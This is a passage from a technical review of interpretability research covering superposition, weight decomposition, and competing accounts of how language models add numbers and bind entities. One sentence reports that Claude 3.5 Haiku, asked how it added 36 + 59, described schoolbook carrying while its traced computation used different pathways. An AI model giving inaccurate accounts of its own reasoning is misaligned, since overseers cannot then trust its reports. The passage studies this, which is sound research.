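Bereska and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found a different pattern. They estimated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents. If qᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity, the count is

exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Four equally active latents count as four features, while four with activity shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. Adversarial training could raise this count when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but it lowered the count when the task was complex or capacity was limited.

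The two findings conflict if robustness always requires fewer features. The measurements themselves need not conflict, because one is of reconstruction error and the other is of how even the activity is. Both also depend on autoencoders whose latents may not match the network's features. A network could also become more robust by storing more features whose overlaps do less harm. That would be compatible with the superposition account, but then counting features could not test the account.

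### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial attacks exploit patterns that help predict an image's label but are easy to disrupt. These may include faint textures that a person would never notice. A network learns them because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the image. On this view, the vulnerability comes mainly from the data, not from how the network stores features.

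The main evidence for the fragile-pattern view came from training on deliberately mislabelled images. Suppose researchers slightly alter pictures of dogs so that a network classifies them as cats, then train a new network on those pictures with the label "cat". The new network does well on ordinary pictures of cats. The alterations must therefore contain information about real cats, as the view predicts.

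Gorton and Lewis answer that the alterations activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which the new network can learn. This answer needs an extra assumption about where the first network's overlaps come from. If they were accidental, there would be little reason to expect another network to learn anything about cats from them. The answer is more plausible if the data shape the overlaps, as in the experiments on transfer.

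The two accounts are compatible. In the artificial task, each input is legitimate evidence for its class, but narrow networks are still vulnerable, so vulnerability does not require fragile patterns. In an image classifier, a fragile pattern might be one of the features in superposition. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature's fragility depends partly on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer. They expect adversarial vulnerability to have several causes.

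### What a match can support

Gorton and Lewis argue that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation. That is reasonable, but the amount of credit depends on how surprising the result would be if the hypothesis were false. An exponent near 1 is not very surprising if averaging also predicts it, and neither is an attack that follows the gradient of a linear network. These results make superposition a plausible contributor to scaling laws and adversarial examples, but they don't show that it is the main cause of either.

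Interventions are more informative, and in toy models they support the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis note that nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so the causal evidence is limited to toy models. A convincing test would change how much features overlap while keeping the data, width and depth fixed, then check whether loss and vulnerability to adversarial examples change by the predicted amounts.

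The superposition explanations of scaling laws and adversarial examples also have to be consistent with each other. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are only slightly more robust to attack, though we might expect them to be much more robust if wider models have less interference. They suggest that larger models also store more features. If the number of features n grows in proportion to the width m, the average error from a fixed number of active features still falls as 1/m, while the worst-case error, which depends on n/m, stays the same. This reconciles the two explanations, but without an independent estimate of n, one could choose a growth rate for it to fit almost any trend in robustness.

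## Decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all treat a direction in activation space as the basic unit of explanation. But activations are only the intermediate results of a computation, and the weights determine how one result leads to the next, so some researchers have proposed explaining a network by breaking its weights into parts. An earlier proposal still explained activations, but divided activation space into regions.

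### Regions where the network is linear

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* starts from the problem that scaling up an activation vector can change a network's answer, even though the vector's direction stays the same. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier labelled it a cheetah. The network's non-linear steps cause this. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 when x is 0.8 but 0.6 when x doubles to 1.6.

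As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Each pattern of on and off neurons therefore defines a flat-sided region of activation space, called a *polytope*, within which the network is linear. The paper proposed that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes in which the network applies similar linear maps.

The researchers tested three predictions:

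- **Regions should have single meanings.** They grouped inputs with similar on-off patterns and found groups with clear themes. However, directions that they found with a standard method also mostly had single meanings, so regions showed no clear advantage.
- **Boundaries should separate classes.** Boundaries were denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small, but it did not appear in an untrained network.
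- **Boundaries should mark where a direction stops being valid.** This was only partly right. Boundaries were dense where the researchers shrank an activation vector, but the predicted class often changed when they enlarged it, where boundaries were sparse.

Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every added neuron. The researchers also conceded that polytopes did not give them features they could understand separately. Two of them, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, later helped develop methods that decompose weights. Those methods must also account for neurons switching on and off, because they evaluate each piece of the weights by its effect on the network's final output.

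### Interference between features in the weights

Suppose researchers have found the right features in two neighbouring layers and want to know which affect which. For each pair, they can calculate a *virtual weight*, which is how much the second feature's reading rises through the direct connection when the first feature rises by 1. Overlapping directions distort these weights. If the French and dog directions have an inner product of 0.2, a layer that copies its input has a virtual weight of 1 from French to French and 0.2 from French to dog, even though the second connection serves no purpose.

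Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They arise naturally if a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections, which is how *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis.

The obvious remedy is to ignore small weights. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in which this fails. It had to approximate

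y = ReLU(Ax + v)

for a random matrix A and a constant vector v, with 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

A more principled test is to remove a weight and see whether the loss rises. But n features have n² virtual weights between them, so ten million features would require 100 trillion tests. Estimates that need less compute did fairly well in a toy model, though the researchers describe their note as preliminary.

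A follow-up from Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The researchers expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the input token "IN" raised the probability that the next token would be "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

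To filter out interference, the researchers removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the model's output, which raised its loss by only 0.01. About 99 million virtual weights remained, roughly 34 times the number of the model's original parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would leave fewer.

### Splitting the weights into a sum

One response is to start from the weights rather than find features first and connect them afterwards. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the rationale: if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there.

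*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced the disputed 50-neuron network, proposed *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and looks for components that satisfy

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network again with only the k largest contributors. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the same output as the original.

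Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, also splits a matrix into simple parts, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that it cannot identify mechanisms in superposition. Singular value decomposition gives at most as many parts as the matrix has dimensions, and their directions are always perpendicular.

The attribution-based method is expensive because each component is as large as the whole network. Researchers also have to choose k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same goals but splits each weight matrix W into smaller pieces:

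W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each piece has *rank one*, which means that it takes the inner product of the incoming activations with v, then adds that multiple of u to the output. One piece might, for example, read the French direction and write a direction that makes French words more likely. The number of pieces C can exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix.

In place of a fixed k, a second network estimates the *causal importance* g of each piece on each token, from 0 for unneeded to 1 for fully needed. The method then multiplies the piece by

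m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training pushes the importance values down while keeping the network's output close to the original.

A related method from the same period, *local loss landscape decomposition*, also looks for directions in weight space that each matter for only a few inputs. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, it tries to reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights.

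### Removing unneeded pieces in any combination

Random values of r seldom produce the most damaging combination of removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the output most. Its method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, trains against both random and adversarial removals. The aim is to be able to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

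This is much stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to treat both as needed.

The stricter rule also discourages splitting, the problem that made "red square" a separate latent in a sparse autoencoder. Consider a matrix that copies vectors in a plane, and ten pieces that each read and write along one of ten evenly spaced directions. For an input along one of those directions, the matching piece alone returns exactly the right vector. If only that piece had to work, the method could mark the other nine as unneeded. But switching all ten on returns a vector five times too long, so the adversary can expose the false split. (The method puts whatever the pieces get wrong about the matrix into a remainder, which always counts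 as unneeded and which the adversary can also remove.)

Bushnaq and colleagues also added a penalty on pieces that the network needs often. Without this penalty, two unrelated computations can merge into one piece if the merged piece still has rank one.

### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Earlier versions of the method had worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They gave the method 38,912 pieces to split the other 24 matrices into. About 10,000 of these had an average importance above a very small threshold, and the model needed about 205 of them on a typical token.

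The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half, the same, twice or four times the original number available. (This count is lower than the 10,000 above because it uses a different threshold.) The comparison was with *transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. Their number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, as it tends to in sparse autoencoders.

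A stable count suggests that the method does not keep splitting the same mechanism, but it doesn't show that the method finds the same pieces each time. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written and 0.52 for the directions read. With their usual training, transcoders scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but they scored only 0.44 or 0.35 when trained to reproduce the model's final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, that weakens the claim that these particular 10,000 pieces are *the* mechanisms of the model.

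With all the pieces on and the remainder removed, the prediction loss was 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. Random removals raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the pieces with some importance raised it to 2.94. That last increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute.

One set of transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 under the conditions it was trained for, with each transcoder receiving the original model's activations. Similar sets raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when later transcoders received the imperfect output of earlier ones. The weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions, which is good evidence that they depend less on the test conditions than transcoders do. This matters for L6, where an account has to predict the effects of new changes.

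### What individual pieces do

Some pieces have clear roles. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query piece, which helps determine which tokens a head attends to, greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, so they could easily miss a mechanism spread over several.

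Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes an angle bracket. After an opening bracket and the letters u and v, separated by a comma, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When they removed two pieces together, that probability fell to 0.046 and the model favoured other closing symbols. This result fits L5, because the pieces lie on a pathway that the researchers had traced from the opening bracket.

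A 14-piece explanation of the same behaviour was less robust. It predicted the closing bracket correctly when the researchers removed all the other pieces, but failed completely when an adversary chose which of them to restore. For a shorter prompt that ended after the u, an explanation built to withstand the adversary needed 162 pieces.

The researchers then tried editing the model by hand. They found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its write direction so that the model would follow with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning with 947 training examples had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA had more side effects on unrelated text than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model has several pieces that seem to deal only with emoticons.

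### When removing unneeded pieces breaks the model

The decomposition fails its own strictest test. The researchers let an adversary choose how strongly to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces and gave it more and more optimisation steps. They measured the damage by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities:

| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
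|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 by the usual calculation. Some combinations of pieces labeled unneeded therefore have a very large effect on the model's output.

Superposition itself may cause part of this failure. Small interference effects normally cancel, but an adversary can make them add up, as with adversarial examples. Here the adversary only has to remove the unused circuits that lower an output and keep those that raise it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue against requiring complete robustness, since even a correct decomposition could fail this way.

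This argument probably doesn't explain the whole failure. To keep the adversary from exploiting the noise in a single text, the researchers made it use the same removals for all 128 texts in a batch. The adversary still broke the model, which suggests more systematic errors. The researchers believe much greater robustness is possible, but they have no settled way to decide how much is enough. One of the main reasons for wanting robust pieces is to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model, and without such a standard it is hard to know when this can be done.

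### Do mechanisms add up?

All these methods except the gradient-based one assume that the weights are a *sum* of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt this. For example, if the layer that stores two features in opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, is followed by a layer that has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. If each feature had its own doubling mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4 instead of the required 2.

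Treating the shared weight as one mechanism works here, but Olah and colleagues argue that this is less natural when features overlap only partly and so share only part of a weight. The combined weight may then be closer to the largest of the separate weights than to their sum.

The language model may show signs of this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Features stored in opposite directions would produce this pattern, although other causes are possible.

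### A new unit of analysis, not a replacement for superposition

Weight decomposition still assumes superposition, but it describes the network through its weights instead of its activations. It allows more pieces than a matrix has dimensions so that it can handle features in superposition, and its defence against the failed robustness test relies on interference. Shi and colleagues class it as one of four families of methods for recovering features, alongside probes and sparse autoencoders.

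The 10,000 pieces also aren't an independent count of features. Every decomposed matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, which has only 768 dimensions, so many of the pieces' directions must overlap. But several pieces may read the same feature, and the researchers did not test whether a decoder could recover more than 768 features at any one layer.

Directions remain part of the explanation too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a newer proposal that ties weight pieces more closely to activations, writes the reconstructed output of a matrix as

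ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + g_C(v_C · x)u_C

This decomposition has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis. Each piece links an input direction of the matrix to an output direction, and its importance g specifies when that link matters.

Decomposing weights instead of activations affects Smith's objection about tacit knowledge, such as a rule for how knights move that exists only in the weights. A weight decomposition could include such a rule, as long as the rule can be split into parts that sum to the whole.

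## Addition and entity binding, where each account covers part of the behaviour

Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how language models add two numbers: by rotating points around circles, by combining many rules of thumb, and by looking up pairs of digits in a memorised table. Experiments support each account, but each leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. The same is true of accounts of entity binding, the task of keeping track of which object belongs to which person in a passage.

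Two accounts of the same behaviour *compete* if they predict different results for the same experiment. They are *complementary* if the model uses both mechanisms, either together or on different inputs. They are at *different levels* if one describes what the model computes and the other describes how its neurons compute it, so both can be entirely correct.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on every addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three models tokenize each of these numbers as a single token, not as separate digits.

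In GPT-J's activations for different numbers, the researchers found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as a component that rises steadily. They proposed that the activation for a number a is a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period T places the numbers on a circle, much like the calendar circles, and the steady component stretches the circles into a helix. To add two numbers on a circle, the model could add their angles. For 36 + 59, this gives:

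| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

The steady component then distinguishes 95 from 195. This method is called the *Clock* algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

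The circle of period 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so small errors matter less. A line alone would also be too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 over the numbers 0 to 99. Adding along this line gave the correct answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

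To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers stored GPT-J's activation at the first number of a problem such as 36 + 59. They then ran a problem with a different first number, inserted the stored activation, and measured how much the *logit* of 95 rose. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.) At the most effective layer, the real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting the helix approximation instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. An approximation using nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and one using a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

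This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition, but the helix does not fully describe how the model represents numbers. On three other tasks, it did worse than the principal components. In one of them, multiplying by 1.5, it restored only 66% of the effect of the real activation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of the answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems when the researchers fixed the rest at their average values. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with a formula based on the helix kept roughly 75% of that performance.

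The researchers did not establish how the model combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but could not isolate this calculation. Other researchers have found small networks that also place numbers on circles but use a different algorithm, called *Pizza*, so finding circles is not enough to identify the algorithm. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although Llama was by far the most accurate at addition.

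This helix is the spiral representation of numbers that Lee and colleagues list among the exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. Like the calendar circles, it fits the wider version of the hypothesis because it is the sum of a line and four periodic parts, most of which are roughly perpendicular to one another.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons rather than the format of the numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems the models answered correctly.

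They first looked for a *circuit*, meaning the parts of a model that a task requires. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average, Llama 3 8B kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers accounted for most of this performance.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first operand. On this account, 158 gets the highest logit because many neurons each raise it slightly, so no single neuron needs to compute the answer.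 Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. This figure counts neurons and doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the heuristics explain. It also depends on categories the researchers chose by looking at the plots. The procedure accepted approximate matches, requiring an overlap of at least 0.6 between the problems that most activated a neuron and those the heuristic covers.

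Interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. Some accuracy may have remained because several heuristics support each answer, so the researchers also removed neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less. This held at every stage of training they tested, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

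The account explains mistakes less well. If Llama 3 8B failed because it had no suitable rules, its wrong answers should involve fewer heuristic neurons than its correct ones, but on average they involved more. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, which may explain the failures. The comparison covered only 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

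### A table of final digits

The third account, from 2025, comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used transcoders to replace parts of the model with more interpretable features. For 36 + 59, the researchers found two main pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other finds the last digit, using a *lookup-table feature* that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

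The same lookup feature was active in texts that don't mention a sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the last digit expected under the account.

This intervention is strong evidence for the role of one feature, but it does not show how much of Claude's addition the lookup table explains. The transcoders also copy the model imperfectly. The largest set for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, so the features may miss some relevant computation.

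### Do the addition accounts conflict?

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use the Clock algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use no robust algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement.

Much of it comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a heuristic on one account and a reading of the circle of period 10 on the other. Even a neuron that detects a range can be built from the helix. For a sum s, suppose that a neuron receives

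cos(2π(s − 165)/100) + 0.01(s − 165)

At s = 165, this equals 1. The wave also peaks at s = 65, but the second term subtracts 1 there, leaving 0. If the neuron is active only above 0.4, it responds to sums from about 150 to 187. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to neurons contains both kinds of term, so each group could count such a neuron as support for its own account.

The lookup table might also provide the step missing from the Clock account. A table with an entry for every pair of final digits would map two positions on the circle of period 10 to a third without a trigonometric identity. The researchers who studied Claude similarly treat the two accounts as complementary. However, some of the important features they found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not match any of the waves.

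The percentages do not show which account is best, because they measure different things. The 86% is the effect of replacing one number's activation, the 96% is the performance of a whole circuit, and the 91% is a share of neurons. The models' mistakes do not show which account is best either. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, which we would expect under any of the accounts if the model gets the last digit right but misjudges the size. The mistakes do count against the idea that GPT-J adds digit by digit and forgets to carry, because answers that were too low by 10 were no more common when the final digits added up to 10 or more.

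An intervention could test whether GPT-J adds with a lookup table or a general trigonometric calculation. Both 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 equal 95, but only the first would use the table entry for 6 and 9. If the model has such a table, removing that entry should impair its answer to the first problem but not the second. If its neurons instead calculate products of sines and cosines, each neuron contributes to many digit pairs, so removing a few should impair both answers. Either result could be consistent with the helix, which describes how the model represents numbers and not how it combines them.

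### Binding by position

*Binding* means linking the items in a passage that belong together. A model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to bind Ann to pie before it can answer who loves pie. Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position. On that account, the model represents pie as part of the second pair and then retrieves the person from that pair.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, report that the evidence for this account was strong for two or three groups of items, while studies with seven groups found that it predicted models' answers poorly. They extended the tests to 20 groups and used nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They proposed that models combine the *positional* mechanism with two others:

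- The **lexical** mechanism finds the answer through the item named in the question. If the question is about Ann, the model looks for the food that it has bound to Ann.
- The **reflexive** mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because each token in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the activation at "pie" can include information about Ann, but the activation at "Ann" can't include anything about pie. If the question is who loves pie, the model therefore can't search for a name labelled with "pie". It first has to retrieve a pointer to the name from later in the text.

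### One input, different answers

On an ordinary passage, all these mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of passages such as these:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source of the inserted activation | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

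They took the activation at the last token of the second passage, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the original. What the model should now say depends on what that activation contains:

- If it contains a position, "second pair", the answer should be **jam**.
- If it contains the name "Ann", the answer should be **ale**.
- If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be **pie**.
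- If it contains nothing relevant, the answer should remain **tea**.

With 20 groups of three items, the inserted position almost completely determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, the positional mechanism predicted the answer only about 20% of the time. Many other answers were near the predicted position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last, which fits the argument about reading order.

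The model might answer "pie" simply because the inserted activation already contains that answer. To test this, the researchers changed the source passage so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the original passage. If the activation contained a pointer, it would no longer point to anything, so we would expect the model not to answer "cod", and it did not. When they inserted the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod", so the model was not simply avoiding words missing from the passage.

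### How well the mixture fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The formula predicts the logit of the item in group i as

w_pos N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l)[i = l] + w_ref(r)[i = r]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional mechanism can also favour neighbouring groups. The width of the curve depends on p. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted it to 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r and divided the rest between validation and testing.

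The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on one of the tasks. The score is 1 if the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

| Mechanisms included | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
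| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper emphasises that the full mixture averages 0.95 while the older account averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. This contrast somewhat understates how much position explains, because the older account, as tested here, puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for an answer from the group next to it. When the probability is spread over nearby groups in a bell curve, position alone averages about 0.76. A large part of the improvement therefore comes from making the positional mechanism imprecise, and the rest comes from adding the other mechanisms.

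The fit is still impressive for such a simple formula, particularly since the formula ignores how the mechanisms strengthen or weaken one another when they point to nearby groups. Qwen 2.5 7B showed similar trends. However, the formula predicts averages over 150 interventions, not individual answers, and the held-out cases differ from the fitted ones only in which groups the mechanisms point to. The fit is therefore only a limited test of L6, mechanistic faithfulness, on the scale from Shi and colleagues.

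In a harder test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed irrelevant sentences between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same until the passage was about ten times as long. With 10,000 extra tokens, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

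### Why binding gives a clearer answer than addition

The experiments refute the claim that models bind items *only* by position. The positional mechanism remains in the new account as one of three complementary mechanisms, which often contribute to the same answer at the same time.

The result for entity binding is clearer than the results for addition because the researchers created cases in which each mechanism predicted a different word, then scored every combination of mechanisms on the same scale. The helix, the heuristics and the lookup table all predict 95 for 36 + 59, and each research group measured success differently. A comparable study of addition would have to change one model's activations so that the accounts predicted different numbers.

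A fair comparison still depends on which inputs researchers choose. Position seemed to explain nearly all of the behaviour when passages contained two or three groups, and it proved weak only in the middle of longer lists. The helix account of addition may have a similar problem. GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers may not extend to three-digit ones. Models such as Gemma 2 9B split numbers into single digits, so they need some further method to combine them.

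## When a partial rival account should replace a hypothesis

In many interpretability disputes, as in the one over addition, a new account does better than the old one on some inputs and worse on others, and some of the behaviour fits neither. Whether the new account should replace the old one depends on the old account's exact claim and on how researchers measure the share of the behaviour that each explains.

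### Stating the claim before the test

A rival can only defeat a hypothesis that is able to fail, which the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis hardly can. The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to replace the general claim with many narrow ones. Before testing, a researcher names the model, the layer, the set of inputs and the feature, and chooses a loss ℓ that scores errors and a tolerance ε. If y(x) is the correct label for input x, the feature is linearly *represented* when some matrix W and vector b satisfy

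average of ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

That the model *uses* the representation is a separate claim. To test it, the researcher specifies an intervention on h(x) and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. Probes bear only on the first claim, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often runs the two together. (They correspond roughly to L2 and L5 on the six-level scale.)

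In the Othello dispute, suppose this scheme sets the tolerance at an error rate of 1%. The claim that the model linearly represents a disc's colour then fails, while the claim that it linearly represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" passes. The claim about colour stays refuted, so nobody has to decide whether the second result rescued it.

The scheme has gaps. If a feature is present on 0.5% of inputs, a probe that always answers "absent" meets an error tolerance of 1%. The definition also doesn't include a comparison with an untrained network or a simple baseline, so researchers have to choose ε with such comparisons in mind. Narrow claims also don't establish a general one by themselves. Under this scheme, "most features in this model are linear" means that most of the narrow claims pass, which depends on which features researchers list.

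Lee and colleagues also considered treating the hypothesis as a statistical one. They cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which tested whether attributes such as age and occupation line up with embeddings better than they would with shuffled pairings. A positive result shows that the match is better than chance, but a rival account would usually propose a different kind of structure, and this test can't decide between the two.

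### Scores that overstate coverage

Researchers have several scores for how much an account covers, and each can be high while the account misses something important.

An autoencoder can explain most of the variance in a model's activations without preserving the model's behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and missed only 1–15% of the variance in its activations. Yet when they removed the missed part from the residual stream, the model became much worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. *RelP* (2025) reports the same result with the same autoencoders. Some of the damage may come from errors that build up from layer to layer, but either way, removing a small part of the variance greatly reduced the model's performance on this task.

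*Loss recovered* measures the effect on predictions instead. Researchers insert the reconstruction into the model and compare the resulting loss with the loss after removing the activations altogether:

(L_removed − L_reconstructed) / (L_removed − L_original)

The weak point of the recovered-loss score is its baseline, because removing a whole layer's activations can damage a model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Measured against uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 10.8, the weight pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found recover 97% of their language model's loss, but they perform only as well as the model did early in its training.

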